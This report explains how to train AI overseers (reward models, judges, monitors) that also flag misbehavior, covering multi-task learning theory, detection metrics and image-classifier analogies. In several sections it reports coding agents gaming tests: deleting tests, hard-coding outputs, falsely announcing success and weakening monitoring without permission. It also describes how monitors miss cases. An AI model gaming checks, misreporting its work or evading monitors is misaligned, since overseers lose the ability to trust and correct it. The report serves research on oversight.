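# When adding a misbehavior-detection objective to a trained overseer helps or hurts

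## Overseers, detection objectives and how to measure interference

An overseer is a machine-learning model trained to score, check or watch the work of another model. AI developers use overseers because people cannot read everything that language models produce. An overseer supplies the reward used to train the other model, and after that model's release it can pick out outputs that a person should look at. Most overseers have a main job, such as ranking answers by quality, and the part of their training that rewards this job is the task objective. A developer may also want the overseer to flag misbehavior, meaning conduct that violates the intent of the task or a safety rule. The part of training that rewards flagging is the detection objective. Published findings on whether the two objectives help, hurt or barely affect each other depend a good deal on which comparisons the researchers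 made.

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) submits a patch for a bug report, and an overseer must both grade the patch and flag the submission if the agent tampered with the tests. Agents do tamper with tests in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions and describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the integration tests were converted. Of the roughly 5,000 sessions made public, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon as cheating in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks.

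### Honest errors, exploits and failed attempts

Four things can have happened when a patch arrives:

| What the agent did | Visible tests | Right grade | Right flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | pass | high | none |
| Tried to fix the bug and got it wrong (honest error) | usually fail | low | none |
| Deleted the test that exposed the bug (successful exploit) | pass | low | tampering |
| Deleted one test while another still failed (failed attempt) | fail | low | tampering |

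Even a perfect grader would give low grades to both honest errors and the two kinds of tampering, so no cut-off on its grades could separate tampering from honest errors. Raw test results are worse because they group the exploit with the real fix, and the failed tampering attempt with the honest error.

The successful exploit is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive. Ordinary false positives arise passively, for instance when tests cover too little and let a buggy patch through, whereas a reward-hacking agent actively looks for a shortcut, such as retrieving the original fix from the internet.

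Gaming and incompetence often look alike, so researchers build tasks that distinguish them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test. An honest agent accepts the failure or stops and reports the faulty test, while a cheating agent makes it pass, for example by returning the wrong value for that test's input. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth) by keeping a case only if the same model answered correctly without a misleading hint and then switched to the hinted wrong answer.

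The line between an attempt and a successful exploit is easier to write down. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, gave each coding run two labels. Let $A$ mean that the final files show a shortcut, such as test tampering or hard-coded outputs, and let $G$ mean that the code passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. Then

$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{exploit}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\,\mathbf{1}[G],$$

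where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the training runs where the agent could edit the tests, 11,003 contained an attempt and only 294 a successful exploit. (The prompt told the agent to pass by any means necessary, so these counts say little about how often agents cheat unprompted.) A detector trained on the exploit label therefore learns from more than 10,700 attempts marked as clean, and it goes on to rank attempts badly. The gap is not always so wide. When the Qwen Team ran an unmonitored model on three software benchmarks, 37.76% of runs triggered a behavior monitor and 28.57% both triggered it and passed the tests.

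### Kinds of overseer

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score and is usually trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate an answer, often with written reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives judging instructions, a user's question and two answers, much as a human labeler would. The model then returns its preference. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies such judges as generative reward models. It also distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score the steps leading to it.

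A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. A monitor reads a model's output, reasoning or internal states to flag misbehavior. Some monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal states of a network whose weights stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues' detector uses states that the coding agent already computes while it writes.

For the submitted patch, a reward model would return a number, a judge might write a short review, and a monitor could read the agent's command log. These roles can overlap, though. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are general-purpose language models that receive a task and a response and fill in one true-or-false field, so they are effectively judges that have been asked a different question.

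### Three ways to combine the objectives

The simplest design uses one score for both objectives. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models of this kind on a mixture of preferences for helpful answers and for harmless ones. In the code example, a tampered patch would get a low score. That may be enough for a training reward, but someone reading the score couldn't tell cheating from a bug.

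A second design uses one network with separate outputs. A reward model can have two heads (small output layers on top of the shared network), one for the grade and one for the probability of tampering. A judge can report both in separate fields of its written answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) goes further by using one set of weights both as an assistant and as an observer that answers questions about the assistant. Training the observer also changes the assistant, so the researchers used a form of distillation (training a model to match another model's outputs) to keep the assistant close to its original behavior.

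The developer can also train separate models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) pairs a helpfulness reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a safety reward model built on the 8-billion version and trained to detect and penalize unsafe answers. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tests grade the submitted code, and a model-based judge then examines only the submissions that passed. A successful hack earns zero reward. Using separate models prevents interference through shared weights, but the models cannot learn from each other, and the developer pays to run both.

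### The joint loss

Joint training means training one set of weights on both objectives. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The joint loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w\,L_{\text{detect}}.$$

With $w = 0$, the model trains on the task alone. As $w$ grows, detection has more influence on each update to the model's weights, which hurts the task wherever the two objectives call for opposite changes. The two losses can have quite different scales, so setting $w = 1$ does not necessarily make the objectives equally important. The extra term is called an auxiliary loss when a developer adds it for its effect on the main objective or on the shared representation.

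For a reward model, $L_{\text{task}}$ is usually the Bradley-Terry loss. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, with $r$ the model's score, it is

$$L_{\text{task}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the better patch scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's implied probability that the first patch is better is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Suppose a detection head also gives a tampered patch a 0.3 probability of tampering. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so detection adds $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ before weighting. At $w = 0.5$, the total loss is $0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80$, and most of it comes from detection. Lowering $w$ to 0.1 reduces the total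 to 0.32, most of which comes from the task.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change it. A flag needs an absolute cut-off, which is one reason to add a term computed on single answers. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of language models, adding such a term, an auxiliary safety loss, to the safety reward model raised the share of unsafe responses it recognized from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its average accuracy at ranking pairs went from 63.7% to 64.5%.

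In a design with one score, the data mixture implicitly sets $w$. Meta trained that safety reward model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. If every example counts equally, the average loss is $0.1\,L_{\text{help}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{safety}}$, which is the joint loss with $w = 9$ up to a constant factor. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety models because it suspected that the tension between being helpful and refusing unsafe requests might confuse a single model, but each model was still trained on some of the other's data.

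### Three questions and the comparisons that answer them

"Does adding detection hurt?" combines three questions, and answering them all requires four models with the same starting point. The figures below are invented. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random tampered submission above a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Grading accuracy | Tampering AUROC |
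|---|---|---|
| Untrained (neither objective) | 60% | 0.60 |
| Task-only training | 80% | 0.66 |
| Detection-only training | 61% | 0.92 |
| Joint training | 78% | 0.88 |

*Does joint training lower task performance?* Compare the joint model with the task-only model on grading. Here it costs two points.

*Does joint training lower detection?* Compare the joint model with the detection-only model on tampering. Here it costs 0.04.

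Side-effect detection is the detection ability a model gains from task training without any detection objective. It is measured by comparing the task-only model with the untrained model. On tampering, the score rises from 0.60 for the untrained model to 0.66 for the task-only model.

Comparing the detection scores of joint and task-only training answers none of these questions. The rise from 0.66 to 0.88 shows only that an overseer gets better at detection when trained on it, and the same is true of the rise from 73.0% to 90.4% in *Llama 2*. The ranking accuracies from the *Llama 2* experiment are evidence about task performance, and they show no loss.

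Tanwar and Atanasova trained helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models from the same starting networks. This is the right design for measuring how much joint training worsens performance on each objective. It can show whether detection arises as a side effect of other training only if the comparison also includes the starting networks.

Researchers call a gain from training on the other objective positive transfer and a loss negative transfer. *When to Transfer* (2025) defines the transfer gain as a model's error on a task when trained on that task alone minus its error after training with the others, so a negative value means harm. Transfer has to be measured separately for each objective, because the same model can improve on one and get worse on another. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), a study of detectors for a fusion experiment,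 compared the ten best models from ordinary joint training on four tasks with single-task baselines. All ten scored below the baseline on one task and above it on another. The study counts even the smallest drop as negative transfer, so repeated training runs are important for telling a real effect from random variation. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models, using three random seeds for each combination of six network architectures and three training regimes. Comparisons should also account for the amount of data, since a joint model trained on twice as many examples may improve for that reason alone.

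### Measuring detection

Suppose the overseer checks 100 submissions, 20 of them tampered with.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The miss rate is the share of misbehavior not flagged, $5/20 = 25\%$. The false alarm rate is the share of benign behavior flagged, $8/80 = 10\%$. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, $15/23 = 65\%$. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.70 here.

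With a lower cut-off, the same overseer flags anything faintly suspicious. Say it now catches 19 of the 20 tampered submissions but also flags 40 clean ones. The miss rate falls from 25% to 5%, and would fall to zero if the overseer flagged everything, but the false alarm rate climbs to 50% and F1 drops to 0.48. The overseer's ability to tell the two groups apart hasn't changed.

Trained monitors can show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on question-answering examples of sycophancy and bias, then tested it on code that games its specification. The miss rate fell from 0.433 to 0.152, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.466 to 0.790. Because the benchmark pairs each gamed solution with a benign one, overall accuracy slipped from about 55% to 53%. The lower miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that detection transferred to a new kind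 of misbehavior. Across the 22 models tested without fine-tuning, low miss rates tended to go with high false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

AUROC does not require a cut-off because it depends only on how the scores rank the submissions. If two tampered submissions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six tampered-clean pairs. The tampered submission scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. A tie counts as half, as *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states. Jiang and colleagues compute AUROC within each programming problem and then average, so that a detector cannot score well just by learning which problems are easy to cheat on.

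A detector with a good AUROC can still be impractical, because most of its flags may be false when misbehavior is rare. Suppose the overseer has the original miss rate of 25% and false alarm rate of 10%, but only 2% of submissions are tampered with, close to the rate of severe monitor evasion that Zhang measured. Out of 1,000 submissions, it catches 15 of the 20 tampered ones and wrongly flags 98 others, so only 13% of its flags are correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a worse result for a real detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of cases positive and a cut-off meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision also varied with the choice of clean cases, from 0.117 with only ordinary benign runs to 0.039 with only deliberately difficult ones.

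A fairer way to compare two overseers is to set the same tolerable false alarm rate for both and see which misses fewer positive cases. This can rank them differently from AUROC. In an exploratory experiment, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) trained a monitor to do well at false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the cut-off set for a 10% limit, it caught 81% of positive cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A variant aimed at a 5% limit did worse, catching 57% instead of 72%.

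## What multi-task learning theory predicts

Joint training is a case of multi-task learning, for which the usual starting point is Rich Caruana's paper "Multitask Learning" (1997). One early motivation, according to *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), was Stein's paradox. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data can lower the total expected error by pulling all the estimates toward a common point, though the error on any single quantity may rise. Similarly, adding a detection objective to an overseer could lower its total error across tasks but raise its error on one of them.

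### The effect of one training step

Training lowers a loss by moving the weights a small distance against its gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Let $g_t$ and $g_d$ be the gradients of the task loss and the detection loss, and let $r$ be the step size. One step on the joint loss changes the weights by $-r(g_t + w\,g_d)$. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights, so

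$$\Delta L_{\text{task}} \approx -r\left(|g_t|^2 + w\, g_t \cdot g_d\right).$$

The first term is the progress the task would make alone. The second is detection's contribution, which has the same sign as $g_t \cdot g_d$. Detection training speeds up progress on the task if this dot product is positive, and slows or reverses it if the dot product is negative, which means the gradients conflict.

For example, the task gradient $g_t = (1, 0)$ and the detection gradient $g_d = (-0.5, 1)$ conflict, because their dot product is $-0.5$. A step of size $r$ along $-(g_t + w g_d)$ changes the task loss by $-r(1 - 0.5w)$, to first order. At $w = 1$, the task loss falls half as much as it would without the detection objective. At $w = 2$ it doesn't change, and above 2 it rises. The detection loss changes by $-r(-0.5 + 1.25w)$, so it falls when $w$ exceeds 0.4. Any weight between 0.4 and 2 therefore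 lowers both losses, even though the gradients conflict.

How large the added objective's weight $w$ can be before performance on the original task stops improving depends on the cosine similarity of the two gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1). If the gradients are equally long and their cosine similarity is −0.1, performance on the original task keeps improving until $w$ reaches 10.

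The formula also covers side-effect detection, where $w = 0$ and the detection loss changes by $-r\,g_t \cdot g_d$. To first order, then, the same dot product determines whether detection training helps the task and whether task training helps detection. In the example, training on the task alone makes detection slightly worse.

*Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to choose which tasks to combine. The method trains all the tasks together once, measures how each task's gradient would affect the other tasks' losses, and groups the tasks accordingly. On Taskonomy, a large computer-vision dataset, this could cut test loss by 10.0% compared with training all the tasks together.

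*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes adding the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient is not negative. Whether to add it can change during training, because two objectives can cooperate early and conflict later. In the paper's example, the main loss is $(\theta - 10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss is $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both losses push $\theta$ upward. At $\theta = 5$, the main loss still pushes it up toward 10, but the auxiliary loss pulls it back toward 0.

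Du and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognize one kind of object, with a second kind as the auxiliary task. When the two kinds were dissimilar, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, ordinary joint training did worse than single-task training throughout. The cosine rule eventually recovered single-task accuracy, but it did not start blocking the auxiliary loss until around step 15,000. The researchers warn that gradient similarity is local, so a negative cosine at one step doesn't prove that the auxiliary loss slows training overall.

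### Why conflict need not mean lasting harm

The derivation is about training loss, whereas a developer cares about error on new cases. Suppose the task is to estimate a single number from 4 samples of variance 1. The sample mean has a mean squared error of $1/4 = 0.25$. Now suppose that detection supplies 4 samples of a related number whose true value differs from the first by $\delta$. Averaging the two sample means halves the variance to 0.125 but introduces a bias of $\delta/2$, so the error is

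$$0.125 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

If the true values differ by 1, the error rises to 0.375. If they differ by 0.4, it falls to 0.165, about a third lower than with the task data alone. The break-even difference is about 0.71.

Joint training would produce this average. If each loss is the squared distance to its own sample mean and $w = 1$, the joint loss is lowest at the midpoint between the two means. The two gradients point in opposite directions there, with a cosine of −1, because moving toward one mean moves away from the other. The cosine is −1 both when $\delta = 0.4$, where sharing helps, and when $\delta = 1$, where it hurts.

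Averaging the two means can hurt when there is more task data. With 100 samples of each number, the task mean alone has an error of 0.01, and averaging at $\delta = 0.4$ raises it to 0.045. So the theory predicts that a second objective helps when task data is scarce and the two objectives are close.

In experiments on images, too, gradient conflict did not reliably predict harm. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize objects in one visual style, either paintings or quick drawings, with the dataset's other styles as auxiliary tasks. Starting from the same half-trained network, they took single joint steps and compared the cosine between the task gradients with the resulting change in validation accuracy. The two were not strongly correlated, and harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. The pattern was similar when they replaced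 the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights, which often opposes the task gradient but is a standard way to reduce overfitting.

*ForkMerge* predicts harm differently, by whether the auxiliary data pull the training distribution away from the cases the model will be tested on. For an overseer, this means that staged attacks that look nothing like ordinary submissions should damage grading more than tampering found among those submissions.

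### Data imbalance, loss weights and capacity

When one objective has much more data than the other, the same shared solution can help one and hurt the other. If the task has 100 samples and detection has 4, with $\delta = 0.4$, the plain average of the two means has an error of 0.105 as an estimate of either number. Estimated separately, the task has an error of 0.01 and detection has an error of 0.25, so averaging cuts detection's error by more than half but raises the task's about tenfold. Overseers will often have this imbalance, because judgments of quality are easier to collect than confirmed cases of misbehavior.

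Lowering the loss weight can undo some of the damage. In the earlier example with 4 samples each and $\delta = 1$, equal weighting raised the task's error from 0.25 to 0.375. With $w = 0.2$ the error is 0.208, lower than with no detection data. *ForkMerge* distinguishes weak negative transfer, which occurs at the chosen weight, from strong negative transfer, which occurs at every positive weight. Only the weak kind is possible in the averaging example, because a small enough weight always helps. This isn't always true of real networks. When the main task was quick drawings, no weight helped in the *ForkMerge* experiments.

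Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, shows several of these effects at once. The dataset has 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness and 840 labels for whether an alloy forms a glass-like solid. A joint model with learned links between the tasks explained less of the variance than separate models did, both in resistivity (84.4% against 89.7%) and in hardness (69.4% against 83.2%). Predictions of both properties got worse even though the angles between gradients were 66 to 75 degrees, below the 90 degrees at which gradients begin to conflict in the dot-product sense. Recall on the glass-forming label rose from 0.617 to 0.722, which Kang counts as a benefit for screening. But AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.912, so the joint model seems to have flagged more alloys without getting better at distinguishing glass-forming alloys from the rest.

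Capacity is the size of the representation that the objectives share. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analyzed a shared module that feeds a separate output layer for each task. In linear regression, each task needs only one dimension of the shared module. If the module has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, a solution exists that fits every task as well as separate training would. The tasks then neither help nor interfere with each other. A smaller module forces the tasks to share dimensions, which can help or hurt them.

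Wu and colleagues also found that two tasks with almost the same correct answer can still interfere if their inputs vary in different directions. Their guarantee for the target task uses $c = \kappa \sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two tasks' true parameter vectors and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the target's inputs vary. If $c$ is at most 1/3 and the other task has enough data, the relative error on the target is, with high probability, at most

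$$6c + \frac{1}{1-3c} \times (\text{the target's noise-to-signal ratio}).$$

Collecting still more data for the other task does not shrink the $6c$ term, which comes from the mismatch between the tasks.

A language model has far more capacity than two objectives need, but adding the second could still hurt an overseer. The linear result shows only that a harmless solution exists, and training may not find it. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) widened the network for a pair of tasks with strong negative transfer, and the harm persisted. The same study found that performance on a target task began to fall after two or more other tasks were added, even though each of them helped on its own. An overseer trained to flag many kinds of misbehavior could have the same problem.

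The most direct test of how network size and data affect multi-task learning is also the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks and compared each two-task network with single-task networks half its size.

| Network and data | Average change from pairing tasks |
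|---|---|
| Small network, 3.9 million images | −1.15% |
| Large network, 3.9 million images | +13.54% |
| Large network, about 200,000 images | +2.6% |

The larger network benefited more from pairing, although big gains on edge detection account for much of the average. Joint training helped less with only 5% of the data, and made most tasks worse, even though it should have helped more when data was scarce. Standley and colleagues gave all losses equal weight and did not search over training settings, so they may have seen harm that a smaller weight would have avoided. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that scarce data always favors sharing.

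They also found that intuition is a poor guide to which tasks train well together. Estimating depth and surface orientation are both three-dimensional problems, yet in the small network the pair did slightly worse when trained together than apart. The benefit of joint training also did not correlate with how well a network trained on one task could be adapted to the other. For overseers, a finding that task training produces side-effect detection may therefore be little evidence about whether joint training works, and vice versa.

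### Gradient surgery and plain weighted sums

If conflict were the main cause of harm, removing it should help. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that does this at every step. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other:

$$g_t \leftarrow g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot g_d}{|g_d|^2}\, g_d,$$

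and likewise for $g_d$. In the earlier example, $g_t$ becomes $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $g_d$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Their sum is $(0.8, 1.4)$, which improves the task loss by $0.8r$, whereas the plain sum of the gradients improves it by $0.5r$.

Yu and colleagues expect conflict between gradients to do damage when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, meaning that the slopes change quickly as the weights move. They do not claim that conflict alone is harmful. Under these conditions, the first-order formula overstates the gain on the dominant objective and understates the loss on the other. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, PCGrad brought an absolute improvement of more than 30%.

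Two later studies cast doubt on whether such methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum. The example shows why they might not. The corrected step $(0.8, 1.4)$ equals $1.5\,g_t + 1.4\,g_d$. Training on the ordinary joint loss would produce the same step with $w = 0.93$ and a step size 1.5 times as large. With two objectives, then, gradient surgery amounts to choosing the weight and step size automatically.

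*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested this on translation from English into French and Chinese. The researchers trained ordinary models with the share of French examples ranging from 10% to 90% and plotted the trade-off between the two languages. PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods gave results on the same curve. Making the model deeper improved both languages and took about as much training time as those methods did.

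Xin and colleagues also replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had about 610,000 examples to French's 41 million. Lowering the training loss for one language still raised it for the other, but weights of about 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French gave the best test results for both. The special methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* without tuning the weights. They minimized the plain sum of the losses and used standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No specialized multi-task optimizer consistently beat that baseline on their image and reinforcement-learning tasks. They suggest that these optimizers work partly by reducing overfitting, which an ordinary penalty does with less computation.

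The dispute continues. *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) still describes gradient conflict as a common source of interference, and reports gains over single-task vision models from training a small separate update for each task and then merging the updates. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) found that giving each task its own copy of the most conflicted layers led transformers (the architecture behind language models) to overfit. PCGrad raised the variance explained by Kang's hardness predictions to 85.5%, higher than the separate model. However, the joint baseline used weights set by dataset size, so this result doesn't show that PCGrad beats a tuned sum.

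Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds. A study of interference can therefore repeat every run with several seeds and still mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for negative transfer.

### How often gradients conflict in language models

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, measured gradients while pretraining language models. One model had a billion parameters and learned from six languages. Another had 750 million and learned from six kinds of English text. Cosines between languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those between kinds of English text stayed mostly positive, though similarity declined as training went on. PCGrad performed about as well as simply mixing the data, since it rarely had a conflict to correct. (Mixing all sources in every batch also beat alternating between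 them.)

If the same held for overseers, a developer could add a detection objective with little risk to performance on the original task. But every "task" in these experiments was next-word prediction on a different body of text. A detection objective may require the overseer to give a new answer about the same text, and developers usually add it in fine-tuning, after pretraining.

Gradients can conflict during fine-tuning even without a detection objective. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, fine-tuned models on eight languages. In Llama-3-8B, cosine similarities between the languages' gradients were often negative. In Qwen3-8B, which started with stronger multilingual skills, they were positive on average, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often the earliest or latest.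 Resolving them locally raised average scores on the training languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over language-balanced sampling.

Safety training is closer to the overseer's case. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task with that of a safety objective. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples, and it fell steadily to −0.16 as the harmful share grew. If the gradients were equally long, the task would still improve at −0.16 as long as the weight on the safety objective stayed below about 6. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative dot products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) scores each attention head (a small component within a layer) by how strongly its safety and utility gradients oppose each other. In reward models, conflict may be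 confined to even smaller parts, since both objectives can depend on the same neurons.

These safety studies trained models to behave safely, whereas an overseer only has to recognize unsafe behavior in others, but they do suggest where conflict would come from. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* found that two objectives hardly interfered on clean data and that conflict came from data that taught the opposite of the safety objective. An overseer's task data can likewise contradict its detection objective. If a developer grades patches by the visible tests alone, a patch that successfully exploits those tests is labeled good work, while the detection label marks it as tampering. An overseer with a single score is then trained to both raise and lower that score for the same patch, and more capacity or data will not resolve the contradiction. An overseer with two heads can learn both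 labels, but its grades for such patches will still be wrong.

### Predictions for overseers

None of this theory says in advance how close "grade the work" and "flag misbehavior" are for a given model. It does imply several things that experiments can check:

1. Detection should gain more from joint training than the task does whenever misbehavior labels are the scarcer kind. If a developer repeats the comparison with more and more task data, any benefit to the task should shrink and may turn into a cost.
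2. Much of the harm seen at one loss weight should disappear at a smaller one. Harm at every positive weight, with the learning rate tuned each time, would point to a real mismatch between the objectives.
3. Detection examples drawn from the overseer's ordinary work should cost the task less than examples from elsewhere.
4. Separate heads should beat a single score where the task labels reward successful exploits. Where the labels agree, the choice should matter less.
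5. Larger overseers should lose less from joint training, but size should not rescue a single score trained on contradictory labels.
6. If the gradients are close to perpendicular, as in the clean-data case above, task training should produce little side-effect detection, and adding detection should cost the task little. Strong side-effect detection would suggest that the objectives share more than the safety studies found.

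## Image classifiers trained to flag unfamiliar inputs

Researchers studied both main questions of this report in image classification before anyone trained language models as overseers. They asked whether a model that is good at its task also detects trouble, and what happens when training adds a detection objective. A classifier's task is to name what a picture shows. Detection here means flagging a picture that belongs to none of the classes the model has learned, or one that the model has labeled wrongly. Neither involves misconduct, and most of the experiments used small networks from 2016 to 2023, so this work serves as background and an analogy for overseers.

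### Confidence as a detector

A classifier computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the classifier's largest softmax probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. With three classes, an image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a top probability of 0.94, while one with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 has a top probability of 0.40. A cut-off between the two would accept the first image and flag the second. Training includes no detection objective, so any ability to detect unfamiliar inputs is a side effect of learning to classify.

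The baseline worked well. Its AUROC for separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The classifiers' error rates were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7%, so the most accurate classifier's confidence was also the best indicator of its mistakes. The baseline's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unrelated scenes was 0.95.

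The probabilities themselves were misleading. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, though the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored higher. The baseline also did worse when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text. Its confidence distinguished words in tweets from words in newspapers with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for words in blogs, which are closer to newspaper style. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat.

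### Accuracy and the detection of new classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether more accurate classifiers are better at noticing classes they never learned. They trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and held out the rest. With CIFAR-10, for example, they trained on six classes and kept the other four for testing. Across the standard benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for telling known classes from new ones.

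That number probably overstates the relationship, because each point in the comparison is one method on one dataset. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and new digits are easy to spot. Both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Differences between datasets could therefore produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference within any single dataset.

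A second comparison avoids this problem. Vaze and colleagues trained networks of many designs to recognize the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested them on 1,000 new classes similar to the known ones and 1,000 dissimilar ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Among the ResNets, a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly new classes.

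Vaze and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy directly by retraining the baseline for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images and with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The retrained baseline's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 0.827, compared with 0.577 in earlier published results. The same changes raised the AUROC of a specialized method for detecting new classes from 0.782 to 0.825. Much of that method's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly trained baseline.

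This is better evidence than a correlation, but the new training recipe changed more than accuracy. For example, it included label smoothing, which acts directly on confidence. Vaze and colleagues' theoretical explanation is also incomplete, because it covers images from the training classes and doesn't determine what the classifier does with an image from a new class. They argue that a better-trained classifier should have more trustworthy confidence, since with unlimited data the usual classification loss is lowest when confidence matches the true rate of correct answers. Correlations between how well language models solve problems and how well they judge answers need the same care.

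### Outlier exposure

The other approach is to train for detection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the classifier a second stream of images, the outliers, which belonged to none of its classes. For a labeled image $x$ with correct class $y$, an outlier $x'$ and $K$ classes, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

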